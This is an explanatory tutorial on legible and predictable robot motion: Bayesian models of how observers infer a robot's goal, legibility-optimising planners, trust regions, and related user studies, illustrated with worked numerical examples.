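# Showing people what a robot is trying to do: legible motion and selected examples

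## What people infer from watching a robot move

People who work beside a robot learn what it is trying to do mostly by watching it. Roboticists have two main ways of making this easier. The robot can bend its motion toward its goal so that a watcher recognises the goal early, which is called legible motion. Or it can show people a few selected examples of its normal behaviour, from which they work out the priorities that produce it. For either method, the designer needs an account of how people infer a robot's purpose from its movement.

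Suppose a robot arm reaches across a table toward one of two cups standing close together, and a person on the other side wants to pick up whichever cup it leaves. For a good part of the reach, starting from when the hand sets off, she can't tell which cup that will be, because the paths to the two cups are almost the same. By the time the paths separate near the end and she can tell, the information is of little use to her.

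Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, measured how this kind of uncertainty resolves. Sixteen people watched animations of small circles moving through a maze toward one of three lettered goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. As long as the path was essentially the shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally. Once the circle took a step past the wall toward one of them, the uncertainty was resolved. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When a circle went around the wall anyway, people rated B less likely before the circle had turned toward any goal, because they were comparing its path with the short cut it had not taken.

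The sample was small, with sixteen people from MIT's subject pool, and a flat maze leaves out almost everything that makes a robot arm's movement hard to interpret. But someone watching an arm at a table makes the same comparison, asking whether the movement so far would make sense for each possible goal.

### Goals and objectives

The scene, which papers often call the "environment", consists of the surroundings, the starting position and the task. The robot's trajectory is the path it takes through the scene over time. The goal is the one end state the robot is heading for in the current scene, in this example the left cup.

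An objective, or reward function, scores all the robot's behaviour in every scene, including how it trades one concern against another. Huang (2019), in the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, writes the objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the distance to other cars. Each feature's weight is a number that sets how much it counts.

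Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes in traffic. It scores each option by multiplying its distance from the nearest car, in metres, by one weight, then subtracting the seconds it loses multiplied by another. Braking and merging behind the other car keeps 10 metres and loses 4 seconds. Speeding up and cutting in keeps 3 metres and loses no time. With both weights at 1, braking scores 6 and cutting in scores 3, so the car brakes. If the weight on time is raised to 3, braking scores −2 and cutting in still scores 3, so the car cuts in.

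Both versions of the car have the same goal lane and differ only in their objective. On an empty road they would drive alike, because there is nobody to keep away from, so a passenger who had only ridden on empty roads could not tell them apart.

### The assumption of efficiency

Movement alone reveals very little about a person's goal. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that somebody who pours water from a bottle into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself shows which. They call this an inverse problem because many different causes would produce the same evidence, just as many arrangements of solid objects would cast the same image on the retina. The visual system handles its version of the problem partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is sometimes false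 but true often enough to be useful.

The principle of rational action holds that people expect an agent to act efficiently toward its goal. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) propose that a goal explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal in the circumstances. As evidence, they describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists interpret longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to take the most efficient route available.

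The most efficient action doesn't always take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, cite experiments in which infants treated a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and others in which infants did not automatically favour a short path if it meant squeezing through a narrow opening. Infants also attribute goals to robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen, so a robot arm doesn't need to look human for people to read purposes into its movements.

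It is hard to judge whether a movement is efficient without knowing what is easy for the body making it. Observers who lack this knowledge fall back on rough guides such as the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, encountered this problem with HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. They asked people to draw the path they expected a hand to take toward one of two objects that stood close together. People drew straight lines for a dot on a screen and for a human arm, but their drawings for HERB were split between straight lines and curves.

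Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background to describe and justify the path they expected, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected an approach from the side, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, a fourth predicted a grasp from above, and the fifth thought the robot would push against the other object as a prop. Five people are too few to show how common each expectation is, but their answers make it unlikely that everyone has the same "efficient" path in mind when the robot's body is unfamiliar. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular observer.

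C is the expected cost, the effort that the observer assumes the robot is trying to minimise. The robot's own measure of cost, such as energy or time, may be different. A motion is efficient when its cost is low by the robot's measure.

### The observer as a Bayesian reasoner

The principle of rational action becomes something a robot can compute with once it is combined with Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

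Here G is a possible goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the movement so far. P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to that goal before the robot moves. P(ξ | G) is the likelihood, the probability of this movement if G were the goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the observer gives to the goal after watching. The sign ∝ means that the products still need to be scaled to add up to one.

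The likelihood is where efficiency comes in. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that an observer never entirely rules out a wasteful path, but finds it exponentially less probable as its expected cost rises. To get the likelihood of a partial movement, they compare all the paths to G that begin this way with all the paths to G whatsoever. Summing over every path is hard, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest member. What is left is simple:

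$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-\text{extra cost}}$$

The extra cost is the cost of the robot's motion so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching G from its current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. An observer would have to accept this much waste to believe that G is the robot's goal.

In the cup example, the hand starts 50 cm from each cup, the cups stand 16 cm apart, and the observer assigns one unit of cost to every 5 cm of path. She has no reason to favour either cup, so each has a prior of 0.5. The hand then travels 20 cm straight toward the left cup.

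If the hand is heading for the left cup, it has 30 cm left to travel, for a total of 50 cm with no waste, so the likelihood is $e^0 = 1$. The right cup is now 31.7 cm away, so a hand heading there would travel 51.7 cm, which is 1.7 cm more than necessary. That is 0.34 units, and the likelihood is $e^{-0.34}$, or about 0.71. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.5 for the left cup and 0.355 for the right. Dividing 0.5 by their sum gives the left cup a probability of 58%, so two fifths of the way through the reach, the observer is only slightly above the 50% she started with. After 40 cm, the waste on the way to the right cup would be 7.5 cm, and the same calculation puts the left cup at 82%.

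The observer's inference depends heavily on both of her starting assumptions. If she knows that this robot takes the right-hand cup seven times out of ten, she gives the left cup only a 38% chance after the first 20 cm, so she would still guess wrong. The 5 cm figure sets how strictly she expects the robot to move efficiently. If she counted one unit per centimetre instead, and started with no expectation about which cup it would take, she would give the left cup about 84% after the same 20 cm. Baker and colleagues' model has a similar parameter, which sets how close to optimal the observer takes the agent to be.

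The claim is that people judge roughly as if they did this arithmetic, not that they do it consciously. In the maze experiment the fit was close, but the version of the model that best matched the ratings allowed the agent's goal to change along the way. The simpler observer in the cup example assumes that the hand has had one goal from the start, and that this goal is one of the two cups.

### From motion to goal, and from goal to motion

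A person who sees a friend spooning coffee into a machine expects a cup of coffee to appear. A person who already knows that the friend is making coffee expects her to fetch water and heat it. Csibra and Gergely call the first inference "action-to-goal" and the second "goal-to-action".

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, applied these two inferences to robots and formally distinguished legible from predictable motion, a distinction the field now uses. Until then, roboticists had often described legibility as an effect of predictable, unsurprising motion. The paper defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the right goal quickly and confidently from what they have seen so far, and predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

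With a single cup on the table, a straight reach is both predictable and legible, because anyone would expect it and it could have no other goal. With two cups close together, the most predictable reach is no longer the most legible. The straight reach to the left cup is the shortest path, which is what an observer expects, so it is the most predictable. Suppose the hand instead sets out 14 degrees to the left of that line. After 20 cm it is 31 cm from the left cup and 34.8 cm from the right one. Its path is then 1 cm longer than necessary if it is going to the left cup, and 4.8 cm longer if it is going to the right. Bayes' rule now gives the left cup a probability of 68%, compared with 58% at the same point in the straight reach. The observer is better able to tell the goal, although she would not have predicted this path had she known it.

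This deliberate departure from the expected path is called exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa compare it to handwriting. People take care to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but use their usual scrawl in a diary, as a friend would expect. The comparison also suggests that legible motion is worthwhile when the observer doesn't already know the robot's goal. To a person who has just told the robot to fetch the left cup, the bend is only an odd detour.

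### Changing the motion or choosing the scene

A goal is only one of the things a robot might need to get across. Huang writes θ* (theta star) for whatever the truth is that people ought to learn, which could be a goal or the full set of weights in an objective. She then uses the same formula for all of it:

$$\arg\max_{\xi_{1:n}} P_H(\theta^* \mid \xi_{1:n})$$

Here $\xi_{1:n}$ are the n pieces of behaviour that a person sees, and the subscript H marks the designer's model of how people update their beliefs. The robot picks the behaviour that makes the observer's posterior on the truth as high as possible. When the truth is an objective, the observer considers how well the trajectory would score under each set of weights she thinks possible, instead of how directly the movement leads to each cup.

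Huang derives the formula by crediting the robot, after each piece of behaviour, with the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to θ*. When these credits are added up, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the total is the same whether the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 or straight from 0.2 to 0.8. The robot can't change the observer's initial belief, so only her final belief matters.

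This makes the formula insensitive to timing, which Huang accepts for simplicity. That seems harmless for a set of examples that a person studies before using the robot. It would be a problem for the cups, because the observer is certain of the goal by the end of every reach. A legibility score therefore has to give extra weight to the early part of the motion.

If the scene is fixed, the robot can raise the posterior only by changing its motion. When the cups are already in place, for example, the arm can only exaggerate its movement. If the robot controls the scene, it can choose where people see it.

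Huang illustrates the second possibility with a dot on a grid. Reaching a dark blue square is worth 10 points, reaching a light blue square is worth 1, and each grey square costs 10. The observer knows that one of the blue squares is worth 10 and the other 1, but she doesn't know which is which or whether grey squares cost anything, so there are four possible objectives. If the dot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps in and the observer learns nothing about the grey squares. If it starts near the light blue square, it passes up the nearby reward and goes around the grey squares to the dark blue one, and the observer's belief settles on the true objective. The dot behaves optimally both times, so the difference in what the observer learns comes only from where the dot starts.

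Designers can often choose which situations people see a robot handle in simulation, but less often in the real world. A carmaker can show a future passenger a simulation of the car merging in heavy traffic. On the road, the passenger sees only the traffic that happens to be there, and Huang thinks a passenger might need hours or even days of riding to form an intuitive sense of how the car drives.

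A robot that controls the scene could in principle also exaggerate its motion. When the aim is to convey an objective, Huang leaves this out for simplicity and shows only optimal behaviour. One practical advantage is that an optimal example also shows what the robot will do if the same scene recurs, so someone who remembers it without inferring anything still learns something true.

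## Planning motion that reveals the goal early

When the cups are already on the table, the robot has to find a path that lets the observer recognise the goal while the information is still useful to her. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, treated this as an optimisation problem. The planner lists the goals the observer might think the robot has and assumes an expected cost C. It uses C to compute what she would believe at each moment of a path, and combines those beliefs into one score. It then adjusts the path in small steps to raise the score.

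### The procedure

The list of candidate goals should include every object the observer might think the robot is heading for, because the calculation divides all of the probability among the goals on the list. Each goal G gets a prior P(G), and the priors can be equal when nobody has a reason to expect one goal over another. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the prior can also reflect what people think the robot can do. For example, a jug that looks too heavy for the arm would start with a low probability.

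The expected cost C takes a whole trajectory and returns a number. In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use the sum of squared velocities:

$$C[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \lVert \xi'(t) \rVert^2 \, dt$$

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t and ξ′(t) is its velocity. Because the velocity is squared, a burst of speed adds more to the cost than the slower stretches subtract, so for a fixed duration the lowest-cost trajectory is a straight line at constant speed. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler cost, the length of the path, which ignores timing. Under either cost, the straight path is the most predictable when nothing is in the way.

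With C in hand, the planner can compute the observer's posterior at any point on the path. If S is the start and Q is the robot's current position, then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

$C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$ is the cost of the motion so far. $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and $V_G(S)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to G. Z scales the results so that they add up to one. The fraction is the full form of the $e^{-\text{extra cost}}$ that gave the probabilities for the two cups. Its denominator corrects for distance, since without it a nearby goal would look more likely than a distant one before the robot had moved.

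The cost of the motion so far is the same whichever goal the observer considers, so it cancels when Z rescales the results:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \exp\left(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\right) P(G)$$

The modelled observer's posterior depends only on the robot's current position, so it is quick to compute. It is also the same whether the hand came straight to Q or looped around the table first. A real person would wonder about the loop, so planners use a trust region to cap the expected cost of the path.

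For a quadratic cost such as squared velocity, counting only the lowest-cost path to each goal changes the result by a constant factor that cancels out. Path length isn't quadratic, so the posterior is a rougher estimate with that cost.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole motion:

$$\text{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{\int f(t)\, p(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

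Here p(t) is the posterior on G* at time t, and f(t) is the weight given to that moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration, so the weight falls linearly from its highest value at the start to zero at the end. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) gives f(t) = t as an example of a weighting that emphasises the early steps, but t grows during the motion, so using it would emphasise the late ones.

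To improve the score, the planner stores the path as a row of waypoints and starts from the most predictable path, the one with the lowest C. It then repeats this update:

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\, M^{-1}\, \nabla \text{Legibility}[\xi_i]$$

The gradient, ∇Legibility, gives, for each waypoint, the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. A larger η makes the step smaller. The matrix M comes from the curvature of C, and multiplying by its inverse spreads each waypoint's shift to its neighbours. The shift shrinks with distance, so the path bends smoothly. The start and the goal stay where they are.

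For a waypoint at position q, the gradient works out, up to a constant, as

$$f(t)\; P(G^* \mid q) \sum_{G} P(G \mid q)\left[\nabla V_G(q) - \nabla V_{G^*}(q)\right]$$

Each bracket points in the direction that makes finishing at another goal less efficient compared with finishing at the true one. The planner weights that direction by the other goal's current probability, so it mainly moves the hand away from the goal the observer is most likely to confuse with the true one. With two goals, the push is strongest when the observer gives each a 50% probability, and it fades as she becomes certain. Because f(t) also gives more weight to early moments, most of the bend appears near the start.

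The exaggerated bend away from the other goal results from the planner's calculations. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program in exaggeration, which is one of the twelve principles of Disney animation.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a hand starts at (0, 0) and is going to a goal at (1, 4). Another goal is at (−1, 4), and both are 4.12 units from the start. The expected cost is five times the path length, and the observer has no prior reason to favour either goal.

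A quarter of the way along the straight path, at (0.25, 1), the hand is 3.09 units from the right goal and 3.25 from the left. The difference is about 0.16, which becomes 0.79 when multiplied by the factor of five. The left goal is therefore $e^{-0.79}$, or 0.45, times as likely as the right one, and the right goal has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.45) = 0.69.

Now suppose the hand goes diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight ahead to the goal. At (1, 1) the right goal is 3 units away and the left goal is 3.61. The cost difference is 3.03, so the left goal is 0.048 times as likely as the right one, and the right goal has a probability of 0.95. The route is 4.41 units long, 7% longer than the straight one.

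The hand gets to (1, 1) about a third of the way through the bent path, so it has had slightly more time to reveal the goal than at (0.25, 1). The table compares the two paths at the same moments, assuming both reaches take the same time and the hand moves at a steady speed. The weights follow T − t, so the final moment has zero weight.

| Share of the reach completed | Weight | Probability of the right goal, straight path | Probability of the right goal, bent path |
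|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 3 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Half | 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Weighted average (legibility) | | 0.685 | 0.767 |

Four fifths of the improvement comes from the quarter mark. By halfway, the observer of the straight path is already at 90%, so there is much less to gain.

The planner would find a bend like this by following the gradient. If the hand is at (0.25, 1), moving it 0.1 units to the right raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.75, while moving it the same distance forward leaves the probability at 0.69. The planner therefore pushes the waypoint almost exactly sideways. The route through (1, 1) has a sharp corner, which the real optimisation would round off.

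### What changes the best path

A direct reach reveals less about the intended goal when the possible goals are close together. If the two goals in the example stood at (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4), the straight path would give the right one a probability of only 0.55 at the quarter mark. Dragan and Srinivasa ran their planner for 1,000 steps on scenes with different spacing between the goals, and it bent the path more when they were closer together.

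Shrinking the whole example by half, so that the goals are half as far away and half as far apart, lowers the probability at the quarter mark from 0.69 to 0.60. The angles are the same, but every detour wastes less distance, so the observer has less evidence of the goal. This is what Dragan and Srinivasa mean when they find that a closer reach needs more exaggeration. It wouldn't apply if the robot stood nearer to the same two cups. With the goals still two units apart but only two units ahead, the straight path would give 0.80 at the quarter mark, because the directions to the goals differ more.

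The time weighting f(t) determines where the path bends. If f(t) falls quickly, the planner exaggerates the motion near the start and may leave the middle ambiguous. A flatter weighting spreads the exaggeration over more of the reach. The right choice depends on when the observer has to act. For example, someone who will reach for the other cup as soon as she can needs the information at the start.

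Exaggeration can't help with every goal. Suppose there is a third cup at (0, 4), between the other two, and the hand is going there. After the hand moves one unit straight ahead, the observer gives the middle cup a 38% chance of being the goal, slightly more than either neighbour. If the hand veers to (0.25, 1) instead, the middle cup falls to 36% and the right one rises to 44%. Every sideways movement makes one of the neighbours seem more likely, so the straight path is already the most legible. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the scene limits legibility. If a designer can move the cups, or add a light or a spoken announcement, that will help more than continuing to adjust the path.

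Obstacles complicate C, because people expect a robot to keep its distance from them. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with the cost from CHOMP, a motion planner that balances smooth movement against clearance. The legible path went much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one to show which of the two goals the robot was heading for. That is reasonable for communication, but the obstacle affects the score only through the observer's expectations, so a builder needs to enforce the robot's real safety margin as a separate constraint.

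Gradient ascent can also stop at a path that no small change improves, even though a very different path would score higher. Obstacles make this more likely, since an initial path on one side of a box may never move to the other side. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths led to different final ones, and they warn that this can happen even with the simple squared-velocity cost. The most predictable path is a sensible default starting point, but gradient ascent can get stuck from there too. A planner can run from several starting paths and keep the best result, but this takes more computing time.

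### Where the observer is sitting

All of this assumes the observer knows exactly where the hand is in three dimensions. Suppose that in the worked example she sits off to the right with her eyes near table height. The two goals now line up one behind the other, and the sideways bend runs along her line of sight, so she can barely see it.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, addressed this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees. Their planner applies C to the projected path, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the planner lifts the hand on its way to that bottle instead of moving it sideways. In their example, the lifted path has no higher cost for the robot than the sideways one, but it is less legible to somebody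 looking down from above.

Objects on the table may also hide part of the movement. While the hand is out of sight, the modelled observer knows where and how long ago it disappeared, and she spreads her belief over the places it could have reached. The hand's hidden motion cannot change that belief, so the gradient is zero there. The planner therefore sends the hand nearly straight through the hidden region and uses the effort it saves for a larger bend where the observer can see it. The hidden route still has no effect on her posterior once the hand reappears.

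Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the hidden-region planner with a dot that passed through a covered area with a small window. Their planner sent the dot through the window, while a planner that ignored the cover exaggerated the motion to the right and missed the window. The experimenters stopped a 22-second video at three points and asked people to guess the goal and rate their confidence, and 94 people gave usable answers. As the model had predicted, people did about equally well with the two paths at 6 seconds and clearly better with the path through the window at 12 seconds. By 18 seconds, with the dot back in view, the gap had almost closed.

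In a test with 196 people viewing from the side, the path planned for that viewpoint also scored significantly higher. But scores for both paths dropped near the end, when the dot came down toward the goal. Several people wrote that the dot seemed to be changing goals. They had taken its upward movement to mean it was heading for the farther bottle, so they took its downward movement to mean the opposite. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest moving above the goal first and then descending vertically, but they had not yet tested this.

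The results for a simulated arm with seven joints are less encouraging. People guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint, compared with 20% when it did not. That is a large improvement, but with two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's opening example, random guessing would be right half the time. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and they propose planning head and torso movements together with the arm's.

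### Where the recipe fails

The procedure needs the C that the observer has in mind, which the designer isn't given. For a dot on a screen, squared velocity works well because people do expect a straight line. But five people had imagined the reach of HERB, the two-armed robot, in five different ways, so no single C could be right for everyone. If C is wrong, the planner miscalculates the observer's beliefs and exaggerates the motion based on that error. C also has to cover everything people have expectations about, which for a robot with a body includes the elbow, wrist and gaze direction as well as the hand.

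Dragan and Srinivasa discuss several ways of finding C. If people expect the robot to move like a human, findings from biomechanics and animation can supply a good approximation. Otherwise, the observer could demonstrate the movement she expects, and the robot could look for a cost that makes her demonstrations optimal. In 2014, learning a cost this way was still an open problem for robots with many joints. Another option is to show people the robot's motion until they come to expect it. In Dragan and Srinivasa's preliminary results, this familiarisation helped with motion generated from squared velocity, but it had severe limitations, especially for less natural costs. They suspect that the robot and the user will both have to adapt.

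Even with the right C, the planner still has to compute $V_G$, the cost to finish, for every candidate goal at every waypoint each time it updates the path. With 100 waypoints, two goals and 1,000 updates, that means 200,000 searches for a lowest-cost path. When C is squared velocity and there are no obstacles, a formula gives $V_G$ immediately. Dragan and Srinivasa used it to plan legible reaches for a seven-joint arm in real time, and the hand traced a path much like the ones in two dimensions. They advise taking this result "with a grain of salt" because they assumed that people expect the joints to move in the simplest way, which may be far from true of a robot that doesn't resemble a person.

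When there are obstacles, the formula no longer applies, and the planner has to approximate $V_G$. The approximation doesn't need to be accurate in general as long as it leads to a legible path. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a planner might ignore some parts of C, which would give a poor estimate of the cost but might make little difference to what the observer infers. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the same legibility formula and assumes that people expect the robot to follow the path a simple feedback controller would take from its current position and velocity.

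### Learning the observer from data

If nobody can write down what people expect, the robot could try to learn it. In 2017, Busch and colleagues had a robot practise movements while people guessed its goal, and used those guesses as the reward. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano note in *SLOT-V* (2022) that a robot that learns movements directly usually has to train again, often with new data, when the scene changes. They instead kept the planner and learned only a model of the observer.

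Their idea is to use gradients to fit the observer model as well as to plan the path. A planner already calculates how the score would change if the path changed. It can calculate the same for changes in the observer model's parameters, and adjust them until the model's predictions match people's real answers. This requires trajectories labeled with the share of people who guessed each goal, which researchers already collect when they test a legible planner.

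SLOT-V's observer is a neural network that scores how strongly one position of the robot's hand, measured relative to a candidate goal, suggests that goal. The system adds up these scores along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. The network handles one goal at a time, so adding another cup to the table doesn't require a new network.

Wallkötter and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 simulated reaches in 250 scenes, which contained two, three, five or six goals, and tested it on scenes with four and eight. The training answers came from four hand-written formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's score and the viewpoint version, rather than from people. On the test scenes, the network matched Dragan and Srinivasa's formula with 92% accuracy and the viewpoint formula with 89%. One kind of network can therefore imitate several different observer models, which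 it would need to do to learn a better one. The experiment could not show whether the network would predict real people better than the formulas do.

Data may be the main obstacle. The network needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy. Wallkötter and colleagues consider that too many for people to label by hand, although an alternative method they adapted for comparison needed ten times as many. They also acknowledge that a neural network is hard to explain and hard to prove safe. Where that matters, they suggest keeping a formula and learning only some of its numbers. In the worked example, this could mean using people's guesses to estimate the factor of five, which sets how strictly the observer expects an efficient path. Estimating one number takes far fewer guesses than training a network.

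Several planners from 2025 and 2026 generate paths in new ways, often with diffusion models, but still rely on a hand-written model of the observer. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) call the posterior "impractical to obtain directly" and replace C and the cost to finish with a bell curve around each goal. A goal becomes more likely as the robot's hand gets closer to it, and the planner can store the result as a simple map of the workspace.

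The new version is similar to Dragan and Srinivasa's posterior, which is already a ratio of bell-shaped terms when the cost is squared velocity, but it leaves out the correction for distance from the start. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of one unit, the middle cup in the three-cup scene gets a probability of 45% before the hand has moved, simply because it is slightly nearer. Shi and colleagues tested their system only in simulation and leave tests with people for future work.

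Jacquet Crétides and colleagues simplify the observer model further. They define a scene as ambiguous if, on the efficient path, the true goal isn't more probable than every other goal by a set margin. To save time, the robot checks whether another goal lies inside an ellipse drawn between the hand and its target, instead of computing these probabilities. It exaggerates its motion only if one does.

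*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans motion for several observers and keeps the 2013 observer model. It uses an explicit cost rather than a learned reward, to give designers more control over what the planner optimizes. It searches with STOMP, which tries random variations of a path and so doesn't need a gradient.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legible motion to shared autonomy, in which a person steers the robot and the robot helps, for example by guiding a gripper toward the object it thinks the person wants. The robot has no goal of its own, so it reveals its guess about the person's goal by moving legibly toward the object it has inferred. It signals its confidence by how much control it takes over. The person already knows the goal but needs to find out whether the robot has understood it.

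## How far to exaggerate

Exaggerated motion is less efficient, because the robot uses more time or energy than the task needs. It is also less predictable, because the observer wouldn't have expected that path had she known the goal. The robot's own cost function measures the lost efficiency, and the observer's expected cost C measures the lost predictability. These losses are equal only when the robot and the observer have the same cost function.

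### What a wider bend buys

In the two-goal example, the hand goes from (0, 0) to the goal at (1, 4), and the other goal is at (−1, 4). Bending out to (1, 1) gave the correct goal a probability of 0.95 at that point and made the route 7% longer than the straight one. Bending out to (2, 1) instead raises the probability there above 0.99, but the route grows to 5.40 units, 31% longer than the straight one.

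The legibility score barely changes:

| Path | Length | Extra length | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 | none | 0.685 |
| Through (1, 1) | 4.41 | 7% | 0.767 |
| Through (2, 1) | 5.40 | 31% | 0.788 |

No path can score above 0.8 here, because the observer starts at 50% and the start carries four tenths of the weight. Per unit of extra path, widening the bend from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the score less than a tenth as much as bending out to (1, 1) did.

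At a constant speed, the wide bend takes 31% more time than the shortest path. If the hand still has to arrive at the same moment, it must move 31% faster, which raises its squared velocity, summed over the motion, by 71%. In either case, an observer who expects the shortest path sees the hand travel 31% farther than necessary.

A motion that takes less energy can even be more surprising. Because of its joints, an arm may use less energy to reach along a curve than along a straight line, but the curve still surprises somebody who expects a straight line. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of predictability often assume that the observer and the robot share a task cost. It calls this assumption "convenient but restrictive" because people's expectations rarely take the form of an explicit cost.

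In the physical user study of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where a person steers and the robot helps, task time rose 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, when the robot moved legibly. The test statistic implies that the task took longer with legible motion in every paired comparison. The person's effort fell by 27%, which might be worth the extra 1.2 seconds to somebody who controls an assistive arm all day and tires easily, but perhaps not to a factory that needs high throughput.

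### Why the planner doesn't stop by itself

The wide bend isn't worthwhile, but a planner that maximises only legibility would still choose it, and would then bend the path further. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in some scenes the optimisation can make motion arbitrarily unpredictable. With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, the gradient at every waypoint points in the direction from the other goal to the true one, and it reaches zero only infinitely far away.

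The two-goal scene shows why. Under that cost, the evidence for the right goal depends on the squared distance to the left goal minus the squared distance to the right one. If the hand is x units to the right of the centre line, the difference is 4x. Each further unit to the right therefore divides the odds of the left goal by the same factor. The probability of the right goal keeps rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

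The arithmetic is correct, but the modelled observer must choose between the goals on her list. When the hand swings far out to the right, the movement is a very inefficient way to reach either goal. The model then rescales two very small likelihoods so that they add up to one, and the goal that fits the movement slightly better receives nearly all the probability. A real observer might decide that the robot is malfunctioning or has a goal that isn't on the list. She might also take the detour for a preference, such as avoiding the left cup.

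In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) calls the missing possibility the "something else" hypothesis. To add it to the example, suppose the observer starts with a 1% suspicion (an invented number) that the robot is after something else and splits the remaining 99% evenly between the two goals. Suppose also that the observer thinks any path would fit a robot with some other goal.

A quarter of the way along the straight path, she gives the right goal 68% and "something else" about 1%. At (1, 1) on the narrow bend, she gives them 88% and 8%. At (2, 1) on the wide bend, the right goal falls to 8% and "something else" rises to 92%, so she now thinks the robot isn't going to either goal. When her list had only the two goals, she gave the right one more than 99% after the same movement. Even if she had started by giving "something else" a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would still reach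 54% at (2, 1).

### The trust region

The remedy is a cap on the expected cost of the whole path:

$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

β (the Greek letter beta) is the highest cost that the designer allows, and the paths that satisfy the condition make up the trust region. Within it, according to Dragan and Srinivasa, the observer still reasons roughly as the model assumes. In the two-goal example, with C at five times the path length, the straight path costs 20.6, the bend through (1, 1) costs 22.1 and the bend through (2, 1) costs 27.0. A β of 23 would allow the narrow bend and exclude the wide one.

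The planner enforces the cap while it climbs, by adding one term to the update:

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\, M^{-1}\left(\nabla \text{Legibility} - \lambda \nabla C\right)$$

While the path's cost C is below the cap β, λ (lambda) is zero and the planner takes the same steps as before. Once C reaches β, the planner calculates the λ that cancels the part of the step that would raise C. The path then moves along the boundary C = β, becoming more legible at the same cost. The planner treats this boundary as flat at each step, which isn't quite true, so it also makes a small correction to bring the cost back to β. λ acts as a penalty on unpredictability, and the planner works out its size from the cap.

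The cap also limits how probable the "something else" hypothesis can become. If the whole path has little extra cost, so does every part of it, because the lowest-cost way to finish from any point can't cost more than the way the robot actually finishes. If "something else" starts with a probability of 1%, capping the extra cost at 1.5 keeps that probability under 9% throughout the reach.

The trust region therefore keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model is wrong, but doesn't correct the model there. Dragan adds that even a planner that computed the "something else" probability exactly would still have to be given a number for the observer's initial suspicion.

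### Do people recognise the goal sooner?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to test the basic trade-off. Three characters (a dot on a screen, the robot HERB and a human) each reached for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, the experimenters made one path with a high predictability score and another with a high legibility score. HERB's predictable path scored 0.54 on predictability, against 0.42 for its legible path. On legibility, the legible path scored 0.67, against 0.63 for the predictable path.

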